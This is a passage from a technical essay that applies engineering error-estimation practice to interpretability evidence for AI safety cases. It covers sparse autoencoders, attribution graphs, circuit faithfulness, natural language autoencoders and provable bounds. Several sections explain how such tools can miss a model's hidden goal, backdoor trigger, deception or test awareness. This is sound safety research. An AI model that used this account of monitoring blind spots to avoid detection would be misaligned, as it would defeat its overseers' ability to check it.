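One way is to bound the right-hand side, which is at most the energy error of *u*ₕ times the energy error of *z*ₕ. Each of these is at most *h*/π, so the error in the integral is at most (*h*/π)² = 0.0063. The true error is 0.0052, which gives an effectivity index of 1.22. The bound is still certified, and it is a good one for this problem. In general, though, multiplying two worst cases ignores any cancellation between positive and negative contributions. *Signed QoI Gaps for Goal-Oriented Error Estimation* (2026) describes the standard bound as reliable but potentially very pessimistic.

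The other way is to replace *z* with a better approximation than *z*ₕ, for example one from a finer mesh. With eight elements for the adjoint, the estimated error in the integral is 0.0039. That is 25% too small, so an engineer who treated it as a bound would be overconfident. With quadratic functions instead of straight segments, the program would find both *z* and the error exactly, but only because this adjoint is a parabola. *Machine-learning error models for approximate solutions to parameterized systems of nonlinear equations* (2018) warns that nothing guarantees a low bias when engineers use dual-weighted residuals in this way. In nonlinear problems, the method also captures the error only to first order.

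Even so, the method made it practical to tailor a calculation to the accuracy of one number. In *Adaptive Finite Element Methods for Partial Differential Equations*, Rannacher demonstrates it on the drag of a body in a viscous flow. The program refines the mesh where the weighted residuals are large, and can leave it coarse in regions that barely affect the drag. AI safety cases also need a specific target, since an explanation that is accurate on average may still be wrong about the few inputs on which the decision depends.

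### Extrapolating from several meshes

Residual methods require access to the equations inside the program, and goal-oriented ones also require an adjoint solver. Engineers who simulate air or water flow often take an easier approach, running the same problem on several meshes and extrapolating from the results. Phillips and Roy (2014) note in *Richardson Extrapolation-based Discretization Uncertainty Estimation for Computational Fluid Dynamics* that this works for almost any kind of simulation and needs no changes to the code.

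The method assumes that the computed value *f* depends on the mesh spacing *h* as

*f*(*h*) ≈ *f*₀ + *Ch*^*p*,

where *f*₀ is the value at zero spacing, *C* is a constant and *p* is the order of convergence. With three meshes, each twice as fine as the last, one can solve for all three unknowns. For the integral of the string's sag, the results are:

| Elements | Computed integral | True error |
| --- | --- | --- |
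| 4 | 0.078125 | 0.005208 |
| 8 | 0.082031 | 0.001302 |
| 16 | 0.083008 | 0.000326 |

Halving the mesh spacing raises the computed value by 0.003906, and halving it again raises the value by 0.000977. The second change is smaller by a factor of 4, or 2², so the observed order is 2. The estimated error on the finest mesh is the last change divided by 2² − 1, or 0.000326, which exactly equals the true error in this example.

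Roache proposed multiplying such an estimate by a safety factor and called the result the Grid Convergence Index. With a factor of 1.25, the index for the string is 0.00041, and the true error is 0.00033. Engineers usually report the index as a percentage of the computed value, here 0.49%. Roache recommended a factor of 3 for studies with only two meshes, which aren't enough to calculate the observed order.

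The index was partly a response to bad reporting, and *Perspective*, the paper that introduced it, is about reporting mesh studies uniformly. Authors used to write that their answer had hardly changed on a finer mesh, which means little unless they also say how much finer. If the order is 2, the remaining error is almost five times the observed change when the spacing shrinks by a factor of 1.1, but a third of the change when the spacing halves. An author could therefore make a result look well converged by barely refining the mesh. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) issued its first quality-control measures for numerical error in flow simulations in 1986, revised them in 1993, and later gave authors specific instructions for calculating and reporting discretisation error.

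The Grid Convergence Index is an estimated bound, because it relies on a trend continuing. According to Phillips and Roy, the generally accepted goal is for 95% of such uncertainty estimates to exceed the true error. They test candidate methods on problems with known exact solutions. They also measure how large the estimates are, because a safety factor of 1,000 would make nearly every estimate exceed the true error, but the estimates would be too large to be informative.

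When the meshes are too coarse, the error may not follow the trend yet. Suppose the string also carries a load that alternates rapidly along its length, so that the exact sag is *x*(1 − *x*)/2 + 0.01 sin²(16π*x*). The added term is zero at every joint of the meshes with 4, 8 and 16 elements, so all three runs produce the same integrals as before, with an observed order of 2 and an index of 0.00041. But the true integral is now 0.088333, so the error on the finest mesh is 0.0053, or 13 times the index. A fourth run with 32 elements would expose the problem, because the computed integral would jump to 0.0883.

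The residual bound still holds in this case, provided that the engineer integrates the load accurately. The alternating load swings between roughly −50 and +50, so the residual is large, and with 16 elements the bound on the error in the integral is 0.014, nearly three times the true error. The bound accounts for the load between the joints, whereas the extrapolation uses only three outputs.

As a safeguard, engineers usually check whether the observed order of convergence is close to the theoretical one. *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, the NPARC Alliance's tutorial for aerospace engineers, uses the pressure recovery of an aircraft engine inlet as its example. Three meshes, from coarse to fine, give 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050. The observed order is 1.79, compared with 2 in theory, and the grid convergence index is 0.103%.

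To check further whether the trend has set in, the tutorial compares the index for the two finer meshes with the index for the two coarser ones. The resulting ratio should be close to 1, and it is 1.002. However, this check is almost uninformative when the order comes from the same three runs, because the ratio then simplifies to the finest answer divided by the middle one, 0.97050/0.96854, which is close to 1 whenever the answers are close to each other. Comparing 1.79 with 2 is more informative.

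Engineers also disagree about how to treat an observed order of 1.79. Roache leaves it to the user to judge whether the observed order is close enough to the theoretical one. Phillips and Roy describe a stricter rule, which gives a second-order method a factor of 1.25 if the observed order is between 1.8 and 2.2 and a factor of 3 otherwise. The inlet's order falls just outside that range, so its index would rise from 0.103% to 0.247%. When the answers oscillate from mesh to mesh, or the observed order is zero or negative, NASA's Turbulence Modeling Resource reports "N/A" instead of an index. These cases are common for local quantities, such as the pressure at one point. Phillips and Roy say that local quantities converge much more slowly on coarse meshes than totals over the whole flow.

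### The loss of Sleipner A

On 23 August 1991, the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform sank in a Norwegian fjord while the crew was lowering it into the water for a test. Everyone on board escaped. The base's impact with the seabed registered as a magnitude 3 earthquake, and the total economic loss was about $700 million.

The base was a cluster of hollow cells, and where three cells met, their walls enclosed a small triangular space that filled with seawater. As the base went deeper, the water pushed harder on these walls. The designers had computed the forces with a finite element model whose mesh was too coarse and had badly shaped elements around the triangular spaces. The model understated the shear force in the walls by 47%. The designers made the walls too thin and anchored the steel reinforcement poorly. At a depth of about 65 metres, a wall cracked and let in more water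 than the pumps could remove. After the accident, a more careful finite element analysis predicted failure at 62 metres.

An understatement of 47% means the true force was almost 1.9 times the computed one, which was more than the safety margins could absorb. The shear force resembles the slope at the string's support, which the four-element mesh understates by 25% even though it gives the sag at the middle exactly. The designers needed an error estimate for the shear force in those particular walls, or at least a second run on a finer mesh. Knowing that the solution was accurate on the whole would not have been enough. The program was widely used and was not at fault, so verifying the code would not have prevented the accident.

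### Comparing the simulation with reality

A simulation can solve its equations accurately and still be wrong, because the equations themselves may be wrong. Data Only Greater's *Grid Convergence Study (Linux)*, part of the documentation for a flow simulation, models the slower flow behind a turbine on five meshes. Extrapolated to zero mesh spacing, the simulation predicts that the flow 1.2 turbine diameters downstream is 35.85% slower than the undisturbed flow. The measured figure is 49.92%. Refining the mesh further wouldn't close this gap, since the extrapolation has already removed most of the discretisation error.

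ASME's standard for validating flow and heat-transfer simulations, V&V 20, starts with this comparison. The comparison error is

*E* = *S* − *D*,

where *S* is the simulated value and *D* the measured data. For the turbine, *E* is −14.07 percentage points. Not all of this is necessarily the fault of the equations. Some may come from the numerical solution, some from inputs such as the speed of the incoming flow, and some from the measurement. Under the standard, engineers estimate a standard uncertainty for each and, if they are independent, combine them:

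*u*_val = √(*u*_num² + *u*_input² + *u*_D²).

Engineers estimate the numerical part, *u*_num, through verification, for instance with a Grid Convergence Index. The model's own error then lies in the range *E* ± *k* × *u*_val, where a *k* of 2 gives roughly 95% confidence if the errors are normally distributed.

Suppose the turbine's uncertainties are 1 point for the numerical solution, 2 for the inputs and 2 for the measurement (these figures are invented). The combined uncertainty is then 3 points, and the model's error is between about −20 and −8 points, so the model clearly underestimates how much the turbine slows the flow. If the measurement uncertainty were 10 points instead, the range would run from about −35 to +6. Because that range includes zero, a careless reader might conclude that the model had passed. A poor experiment can make a model look consistent with the data more easily,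 so engineers need to report the combined uncertainty together with *E*.

Validation also applies only where somebody has taken measurements. V&V 20 covers a simulation's accuracy at specified validation points and leaves other conditions to engineering judgement. If engineers have tested a pump at several speeds, they can interpolate between those speeds with some confidence. Predicting its behaviour at twice the highest tested speed is much riskier, because physical effects that were too weak to matter in the tests may dominate. The residual doesn't help with this, since it only measures how well the program solved the equations it was given.

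In January 2003, a piece of foam struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch, and engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater. They had calibrated Crater on debris hundreds of times smaller in volume. It predicted damage deeper than the heat-protection tiles were thick, but the engineers discounted this because they regarded Crater as conservative. Columbia broke up on re-entry, killing all seven astronauts. The foam had hit a panel on the wing's leading edge, which was made of a different material from the tiles. Because the engineers used Crater so far outside its tested range, its prediction gave them little basis for judging whether the shuttle was safe.

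NASA wrote its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, in response to the investigation of that accident. Under the original 2008 version, analysts rate a simulation from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including verification, validation, the quality of the input data and the record of earlier use. They also assess how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be and how much the decision relies on the simulation. The standard applies more strictly as the consequences and the reliance increase.

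ASME's V&V 40, published in 2018 for medical devices, centres on this principle. Engineers first state the question and exactly how they will use the simulation to answer it. They then judge the model risk, which combines the simulation's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision. The higher the risk, the more rigorous the verification and validation must be. For example, a simulation of how much a pump damages blood cells needs only modest support if surgeons will use the pump for a few hours and laboratory tests also measure the damage. The same simulation needs much stronger support if the pump will keep a patient alive for months and there are few other tests.

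V&V 40 doesn't specify how small the error must be for a given risk. Engineers have to set that limit and defend it to a regulator, and two competent teams could choose different limits. But they have to explain their choice before relying on the result, and AI developers could do the same for interpretability evidence.

### Neural networks that solve differential equations

The clearest evidence that engineers can certify an error bound for a neural network comes from networks that replace the simulation program. A physics-informed neural network takes a position or time as input and outputs an approximate solution of a differential equation. Researchers train it by penalising the residual at a sample of points. The residual could still be large between those points, so a low training residual does not prove that the solution is accurate.

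Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban (2025), in *A Posteriori Certification of PDE Approximations with Particular Application to Neural Networks*, treat the network as a black box and make no assumptions about its architecture or training. If *B* is the operator in a well-posed equation *Bu* = *f*, the residual of any approximation *ũ* is *f* − *Bũ*, and

*c*‖residual‖ ≤ ‖*u* − *ũ*‖ ≤ *C*‖residual‖.

The constants depend on the equation, not the network. Engineers have to measure the residual in a particular norm, which is hard to compute, and the average squared residual from training is generally not an adequate substitute.

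For the string, the constant *C* is 1/π when the approximation is smooth and zero at both supports. If a network's residual is at most 0.01 everywhere, its energy error is at most 0.0032. The finite element bound had an extra factor of *h* because the finite element solution was exact at the joints. A neural network lacks this property, so its residual must be smaller to give the same guarantee.

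To avoid difficult calculations on complicated shapes, Ernst and colleagues enclose the shape in a simpler one, such as a square, and compute the upper bound there. In their first experiment, the simplest version of this bound was about 100 times the true error. Adding a penalty for activity outside the original shape brought it as close to the true error as they wished. The bound also needs verification, because it is itself the result of a numerical calculation. In another experiment, computing the bound on a coarse mesh gave values up to 20% below a high-accuracy reference value. The shortfall disappeared on a mesh eight times as fine.

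Fanaskov, Rudikov and Oseledets (2024), in *Neural functional a posteriori error estimates*, take a different route, in which the bound contains a free function that they call a certificate. For the string, the certificate *y* is a guess at the slope of the exact solution, and

‖*u*′ − *ũ*′‖ ≤ ‖*ũ*′ − *y*‖ + (1/π)‖1 + *y*′‖.

The inequality holds for every reasonably smooth *y*. If *y* is the exact slope, 1/2 − *x*, the last term vanishes and the bound for the four-element solution equals the true error, 0.0722. With the guess *y* = 0, the bound is 0.598, about eight times the true error but still correct. Fanaskov and colleagues use this property to let a second neural network propose the certificate. If that network does badly, the bound is looser but still holds, so its validity doesn't depend on trusting the network.

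For equations that describe change over time, small errors can grow. Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in *Certified machine learning*, proved that the error at time *t* is at most

exp(*Lt*) × (initial error) + ∫₀ᵗ exp(*L*(*t* − *s*)) *δ*(*s*) d*s*,

where *δ* is an upper limit on the size of the residual and *L* is the equation's Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly two nearby solutions can move apart. The exponential can make the bound useless. One of their examples is *x*′ = −2*x*, for which *L* is 2. An initial error of 0.01 would contribute 0.55 to the bound at *t* = 2. In reality, solutions of this equation move towards each other, and a sharper version of the theorem for linear equations reduces the contribution to 0.0002.

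*Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs* (Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov, 2026) obtains a similar improvement for some nonlinear equations and adds a lower bound. In one test, where the solution spirals outwards, the true error at the end was 0.0386. The method placed it between 0.0330 and 0.0601, while the bound with the Lipschitz constant was about 22.7, because the rotation makes that constant large without moving nearby solutions apart. Even the improved bound can be very loose. In a test with 96 variables that change at very different speeds, the final upper bound was more than 5,000 times the true error.

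These guarantees also depend on constants that someone must prove or estimate. Hillebrecht and Unger suggest estimating *L* from the training points, and warn that too few points may make the estimate too small and the bound invalid. Huseynov and colleagues require both the exact and the approximate solution to stay within a region where their constants hold. They call a result "conditionally rigorous" if the limits on the bound's own numerical error come from sampled data instead of a proof. A developer who claims a certified bound for an AI system would need to state just as explicitly which constants are proved and which are estimated.

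All of these methods certify the network's output without requiring anyone to understand how the network produced it. They work because the differential equation defines the right answer independently of the network. There is no comparable equation for what a language model's activations should be if the model has no hidden goal. For an interpretability claim, the closest substitute for a residual is therefore the discrepancy between what an explanation predicts and what the network does.

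## Can the gap between an explanation and the network be measured?

Interpretability researchers have an advantage over engineers who run simulations because they can run the exact solution, the network itself, on any input. If an explanation implies that a model will refuse a certain request, they can send the request and see whether it does. Any discrepancy between the explanation and the network is the true error on that input, so they don't have to estimate it.

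Let *q* be the quantity of interest, for example how strongly the model prefers refusing to complying. The discrepancy on an input *x* is

*d*(*x*) = *q*_explanation(*x*) − *q*_network(*x*).

Researchers can compute *d*(*x*) for as many inputs as their computing resources allow, but that doesn't give them its largest value over all inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens, so showing that none of them produces a large discrepancy would take a proof.

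A separate problem is that no equation defines deception. Researchers can run the network to measure its output and how much an internal component contributes to it, but not to determine whether that contribution is deception. They can therefore use the network as the reference solution for a claim such as "removing this feature lowers the refusal score by 2", but not for "this feature represents deception".

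### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

A sparse autoencoder replaces an activation *x* with a reconstruction *x̂*, built from a few learned features. Researchers usually measure how good the reconstruction is by the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (mean of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²) / (mean of ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²),

where *x̄* is the average activation. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time.

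A high explained variance can make the error look smaller than it is, because variance is a squared quantity. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a small study of activations from aircraft images, reports an explained variance of 0.9978 on test images. Only 0.22% of the variance is unexplained, but the typical length of the reconstruction error *x* − *x̂* is √0.0022, or 4.7%, of the typical distance between an activation and the average activation.

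Another common measure is the effect on the network's predictions. Researchers put *x̂* in place of *x*, let the network continue, and record its prediction loss (lower is better). They compare this with the loss *L* of the intact network and with the loss after an ablation, which means deleting the activation or overwriting it with something uninformative:

loss recovered = (*L*_ablated − *L*_reconstructed) / (*L*_ablated − *L*).

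The percentage of loss recovered depends heavily on the ablation. Suppose the intact network has a loss of 2.0, and replacing an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction raises it to 2.2. If setting the activation to zero raises the loss to 12, the autoencoder recovers 98% of the loss. If replacing the activation with its average raises the loss only to 4, the same autoencoder recovers 90%. The reconstruction raises the loss by 0.2 in both cases, so that increase is the safer figure to compare across studies of the same model.

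*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits an autoencoder's reconstruction error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a part that it can't, then adds each part back separately and measures the loss recovered. In autoencoders for one layer of a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, both parts affected the loss roughly in proportion to their size. The size of the error is thus a fair guide to its effect on predicting ordinary text, but a safety case usually depends on a much narrower output.

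### How a 5% error can be harmless or decisive

Engineers handle narrow outputs by weighting the residual by its effect on the quantity of interest. The natural weight for a network is the gradient ∇*q*, which gives the change in *q* per unit of change in each part of the activation. To first order,

*q*(*x*) − *q*(*x̂*) ≈ ∇*q* · (*x* − *x̂*).

Take a toy activation with three numbers, *x* = (8, 6, 0.5), and a refusal score *q* = 4*x*₃ − 0.5, where the model refuses if the score is positive. The score here is 1.5, so the model refuses. The gradient is (0, 0, 4). Two autoencoders reconstruct this activation with errors of equal size:

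| Reconstruction | Left-over | Size relative to *x* | Gradient × left-over | Resulting score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (7.5, 6, 0.5) | (0.5, 0, 0) | 5% | 0 | 1.5 (refuses) |
| (8, 6, 0) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 5% | 2 | −0.5 (complies) |

The first error doesn't affect the decision, but the second reverses it. An autoencoder with no feature for the third direction would make the second error every time. Learning that feature would do little to lower the training loss, since the direction accounts for only 0.25% of the activation's squared length.

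In a real model with 4,096 dimensions and the same lengths, a left-over in a random direction would typically change the score by only 2/√4096, or about 0.03. But the left-over may not be random with respect to refusal, because the autoencoder may well have no feature for a rare concept that matters for safety.

An average over inputs can mislead in the same way. An average error of 5% could come from a 5% error on every input, or from a 100% error on one input in twenty and no error on the rest. If those are the inputs that activate a backdoor, the explanation fails on the inputs for which the safety case needs it.

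The gradient can be a bad approximation. Suppose instead that the score is zero until *x*₃ reaches 0.3, and then rises by 10 per unit. The score is 2 at the original activation, *x*₃ = 0.5, and 0 at a reconstruction with *x*₃ = 0, so the true error is 2. The gradient is 0 at the reconstruction, which gives an estimated error of 0, and 10 at the original activation, which gives an estimate of 5. The effectivity index (estimated error divided by true error) is therefore 0 or 2.5, depending on where the researchers take the gradient.

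Researchers can check how much a reconstruction's errors matter by running the network with the reconstruction in place. The gradient is more useful for screening, because one backward pass can estimate how much errors in thousands of components matter. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary notes, reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether steering with it will change behaviour. This is some support for judging features, and errors, by what they affect later in the network.

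### Error terms in attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows which features contributed to which others, and to the output, on a single prompt. To make one, researchers first train a substitute whose parts are easier to read, so the graph describes the substitute's computation rather than the original network's. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, compare this to the way biologists study a convenient organism and draw conclusions about another because the two are similar.

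The substitute makes some error in each layer. Researchers usually add the missing amount back as an "error term", so that the graph reproduces the original network's output on that prompt. This agreement is not evidence for the explanation, because the error terms guarantee it. A better measure of the gap is how much of the influence on the output comes through the error terms, which the graph does not explain.

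The unexplained share can look small because large error terms cancel. Suppose features contribute 1.6 to a refusal score of 2.0, and two error terms contribute +3.0 and −2.6. The error terms sum to 0.4, or 20% of the score, but they might not cancel on a slightly different prompt. Adding up their absolute values gives 5.6, which shows that the unexplained influences are much larger than the explained ones.

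Researchers can also test a graph by intervening. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. According to the graph, a "Texas" feature became active on the way to the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The feature they changed belongs to the substitute, but the answer came from the original network. A badly wrong substitute would tend to predict effects that don't occur, so the test partly makes up for relying on a substitute. The test takes a lot of human work for each prompt.

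### How the choice of ablation changes a circuit's score

To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the network can still do the task. The most studied example is a circuit in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The model should answer "Mary". Its preference for "Mary" is the difference between the scores it gives to the right and the wrong name, and the circuit's faithfulness is the share of this preference that survives:

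faithfulness = (preference with only the circuit intact) / (preference of the full model).

The researchers who found the circuit reported a faithfulness of 87%. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) repeated the test with reasonable variations. These included ablating individual connections instead of whole components, ablating all positions in the sentence instead of the ones the circuit specifies, and overwriting activations with those from one other sentence instead of an average over many. Depending on these choices, the faithfulness came out above 100% or below 0%. The version closest to the original hypothesis had a median well over 100%, which means the circuit alone favored the right name more strongly than the full model did.

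The variations differ partly because they give the circuit different tasks. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences keeps what those sentences share, including that the next word is a name, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. Setting the activations to zero removes that shared information, so the circuit also has to predict that a name comes next.

Miller and colleagues confirmed this in tiny networks compiled from known programs. One connection carried only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. The circuit needs that connection if the ablation sets it to zero, but not if the ablation swaps in the value from another input. Automated search methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit, but they found all of it once the researchers used the same kind of ablation to run the search and to define the correct circuit.

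The score also depends on whether the preferences are averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model's preferences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 98%. Dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. In the GPT-2 circuit, a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, and the scores varied widely even without them. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They recommend also reporting the worst case, which a safety case would usually need.

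The entire network is a perfectly faithful circuit, so faithfulness alone isn't enough. Researchers also check whether the circuit is small and whether it is complete, meaning that the network can't do the task without it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures all three, and compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. Every circuit scored better than all 100 of its random sets, so its score isn't one that any set of that size would get. But this is a weak test, because a random set of connections will rarely do anything useful.

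Causal scrubbing, a method from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests more of the explanation. According to *Causal Scrubbing*, a hypothesis about a network defines which activations researchers can resample without affecting behaviour. For example, if a component only records whether a sentence is a question, replacing its activation on one question with its activation on any other question should not change the network's behaviour. If the network's performance falls, the component must carry other information that the network uses.

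This test is demanding, but some wrong explanations pass it. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal et al., 2025) discusses a case in which a component stores 1/*x* but is explained as storing *x*. Any two inputs with the same *x* also have the same 1/*x*, so swapping their activations changes nothing, and the wrong explanation gets the same perfect score as the correct one.

Geiger (2025) shows that causal scrubbing, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and steering all fit into one mathematical framework, causal abstraction, in which faithfulness comes in degrees. This makes it easier to state exactly what a test did. Researchers still have to choose the intervention, and a faithfulness score means little unless the reader knows which one they chose.

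### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic) introduced a tool that describes activations in English. The tool consists of two adapted copies of the model under study, called the verbaliser and the reconstructor. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor then estimates the activation from these passages alone.

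The researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, so that the verbaliser starts out writing readable text. They then reward the verbaliser when the reconstructor comes close to the original activation and penalise it for drifting too far from its initial style, but neither stage rewards it for writing true text.

The explained variance was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage, and 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished versions for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. With 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, the reconstruction error is 45% to 63% of the typical distance between an activation and the average activation. That is roughly ten times the relative error in the aircraft study, and the missing part could easily include a direction that matters. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that explained variance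 drops little when the tool is used on lightly fine-tuned versions of the model. This is convenient for developers, but the explained variance could stay high even if the tool missed the one thing that fine-tuning changed.

Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the text is accurate. Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstructor only needs enough information to identify the activation, and that a sentence can provide this while describing the activation wrongly. Similarly, a reader can find a library book by its shelf mark without learning what the book says.

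Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the two copies shared a private code by paraphrasing the text, shuffling its passages and translating it into French. The explained variance fell only slightly, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. They also compared the text's claims about the input with the input itself. A substantial share were false, and this share stayed roughly flat during training. General themes were more reliable than details. For example, when given a passage about Korean historical records, the tool named a source that the passage didn't mention.

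Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy for checking individual claims. Claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. All these checks concern claims about the input text, which someone can verify by reading it, so they don't give an error rate for claims about the model's internal reasoning.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measures the problem in the four versions that Anthropic released for open models. A judge model found that the source text did not support, or contradicted, between 76% and 93% of the claims. In one example from a Qwen model, the text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gives three other names. The explanations were still informative, since another judge,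 given only the explanation, picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

Some of the unsupported claims may correctly describe the activation, such as when the model was already preparing a word that isn't in the text, but this is less likely to explain the wrong names. Lek and colleagues also retrained the tool on three models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic had found that their rate stayed flat. The two teams used different models and judges, which may explain the difference, but neither found that better reconstruction made the explanations more truthful.

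One cause may be that the reward gives no credit for some true and informative descriptions. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "north or south" rules out half the possibilities, but the average of north and south is zero, the same as the average of all four directions. The description therefore doesn't improve the reconstructor's guess, and the verbaliser isn't rewarded for it. Lek and colleagues propose a training method that does reward such information. Most claims were still unsupported with this method, but the share fell from 78–84% to 61–73%.

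A stricter test would use material whose correct description is known in advance. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) does this with stories and marketplace scenarios generated from templates. It evaluates each claim separately and scores the verbaliser's text with two reconstructors, one trained alongside the verbaliser and one independent. If the verbaliser and the reconstructor trained with it had developed a private code, the independent reconstructor shouldn't be able to decode it.

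Researchers can also edit a description, turn both versions back into activations, and steer the model with the difference. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of a half-finished couplet, Opus 4.6 changed its rhyme to match about half the time. When they edited another description so that even numbers earned a penalty instead of a reward, the model gave odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation influences the choice, but point out that a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs, would respond to the edit in the same way.

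The same dispute affects scores for test awareness. With the language tool, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding work, both conversations about designing evaluations. A score like Anthropic's 43% for Mythos 5.2 needs this kind of false-alarm check, although with 50 transcripts the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%. The score moved in the expected direction when they made tests more realistic or steered the model, but a representation of "this prompt looks artificial" would move in the same direction as a belief in being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the score isn't calibrated and recommend it only for comparisons.

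A more direct test is whether such descriptions help predict what the network will do. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours, edited the prompts, and asked AI agents to predict how the model's behaviour would change. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents who only read the transcript. The tools may still be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but this result weakens the case for citing their output as evidence about behaviour.

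### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Suppose a researcher labels a feature "deception" because it is active when characters in stories lie. The label may predict the feature's activity very well, but if every lie in the sample occurs in a story, "fiction about liars" would predict it equally well, and no measurement on that sample could distinguish the two labels. Šekrst and Geld note that OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this weakness in 2023, when they first automated the labelling of neurons.

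An explanation with several steps can fail in a further way, by giving the right output for the wrong reasons. Palumbo and colleagues therefore treat an explanation as a program and compare it with the network at every step. They need one function that translates activations into the program's symbols, and another that translates them back. A valid explanation must meet four conditions, each on all but a fraction *ε* of inputs:

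| Condition | What the researchers check |
| --- | --- |
| Prefix equivalence | The program, run from the start to step *i*, gives the symbols they read from the network at that point |
| Component equivalence | Step *i* alone, given the symbols from the network just before it, gives the right next symbols |
| Prefix replaceability | The final output stays the same when the program replaces the network up to step *i* |
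| Component replaceability | The final output stays the same when the program replaces only step *i* |

They applied this to a small network that decides whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five variables is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false makes the whole formula true. According to their explanation, the network first reads off the clauses, and then 34 neurons try out different assignments. They compared a simple account of what makes each neuron active with a more detailed one based on decision trees. The figures are 95% upper limits on *ε*:

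| Account of the neurons | Wrong about the state of at least one neuron | Wrong about the final answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

A researcher who compared only the final answers would prefer the simple account, even though it describes the network's internal state much less accurately. That could be a serious mistake when evaluating a claim about a hidden goal, because such a claim is about the internal state.

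Checking every component separately isn't enough either, because errors can accumulate. If each step fails on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs, the strongest general guarantee is that a chain of *i* steps fails on at most *iε*. With an error of 1% per step, this bound reaches 100% at 100 steps and no longer guarantees anything. In one experiment, Palumbo and colleagues randomly replaced 1% of the clauses in the first step of their explanation. The error of the whole chain rose from 1.28% to 3.15%, while the error of the last step on its own stayed at 0.43%.

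As with ablations, the results depend on a choice, in this case when to count two symbols as equal. If "*a* or *b*" counted as the same clause as "*b* or *a*", the explanation's first step had no mismatches in the test set, and the upper limit on its error was 0.004%. The limit rose to 85% if the order mattered. Ignoring the order is reasonable because the order makes no logical difference and had little effect on the rest of the network. It would be much harder to decide which differences to ignore in a claim about deception.

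The translating functions need limits too. If they can do arbitrary calculations, one of them can turn 1/*x* into *x*, and the wrong explanation passes again. Palumbo and colleagues show that it would fail if only linear functions were allowed.

The approach works well for this network because "satisfiable" has an exact definition, which an ordinary program can check a formula against. This definition serves the same purpose as the differential equation in a simulation. For a claim about deception, the function that translates activations into symbols would be something like a probe with the outputs "deceptive" and "honest". Researchers could measure how consistently those symbols fit the rest of the explanation, and all four values of *ε* could be small. The values would not change if researchers renamed the symbols to "role-play" and "not role-play".

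## Which interpretability claims can be proved within a bound?

Since 2024, researchers have proved several kinds of claims about the internals of neural networks, some of which bound the error even on untested inputs. So far they have had to limit proofs that hold for every possible input to tiny networks, and proofs about language models to inputs close to particular ones.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

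This work began with a toy task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer with a single attention head and no MLPs, the blocks of ordinary neurons that do much of the computation in a real language model. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

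The researchers found that the models find the largest number using an attention head that gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it would give a number one lower, and then copies what it attends to. If the input is one 12 and three 11s, the 12 gets 53% of the attention. If the other three numbers are all 7s, the 12 gets more than 99%.

Each proof consists of a program that reads a model's weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The researchers use their explanation of the model to find shortcuts for the program. Where the explanation treats part of the model as unimportant, the program assumes worst-case values for that part and counts an input as correct only if the model would still get it right. A wrong explanation therefore makes the bound loose, but not false.

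The proofs differ in how much of the explanation they use:

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
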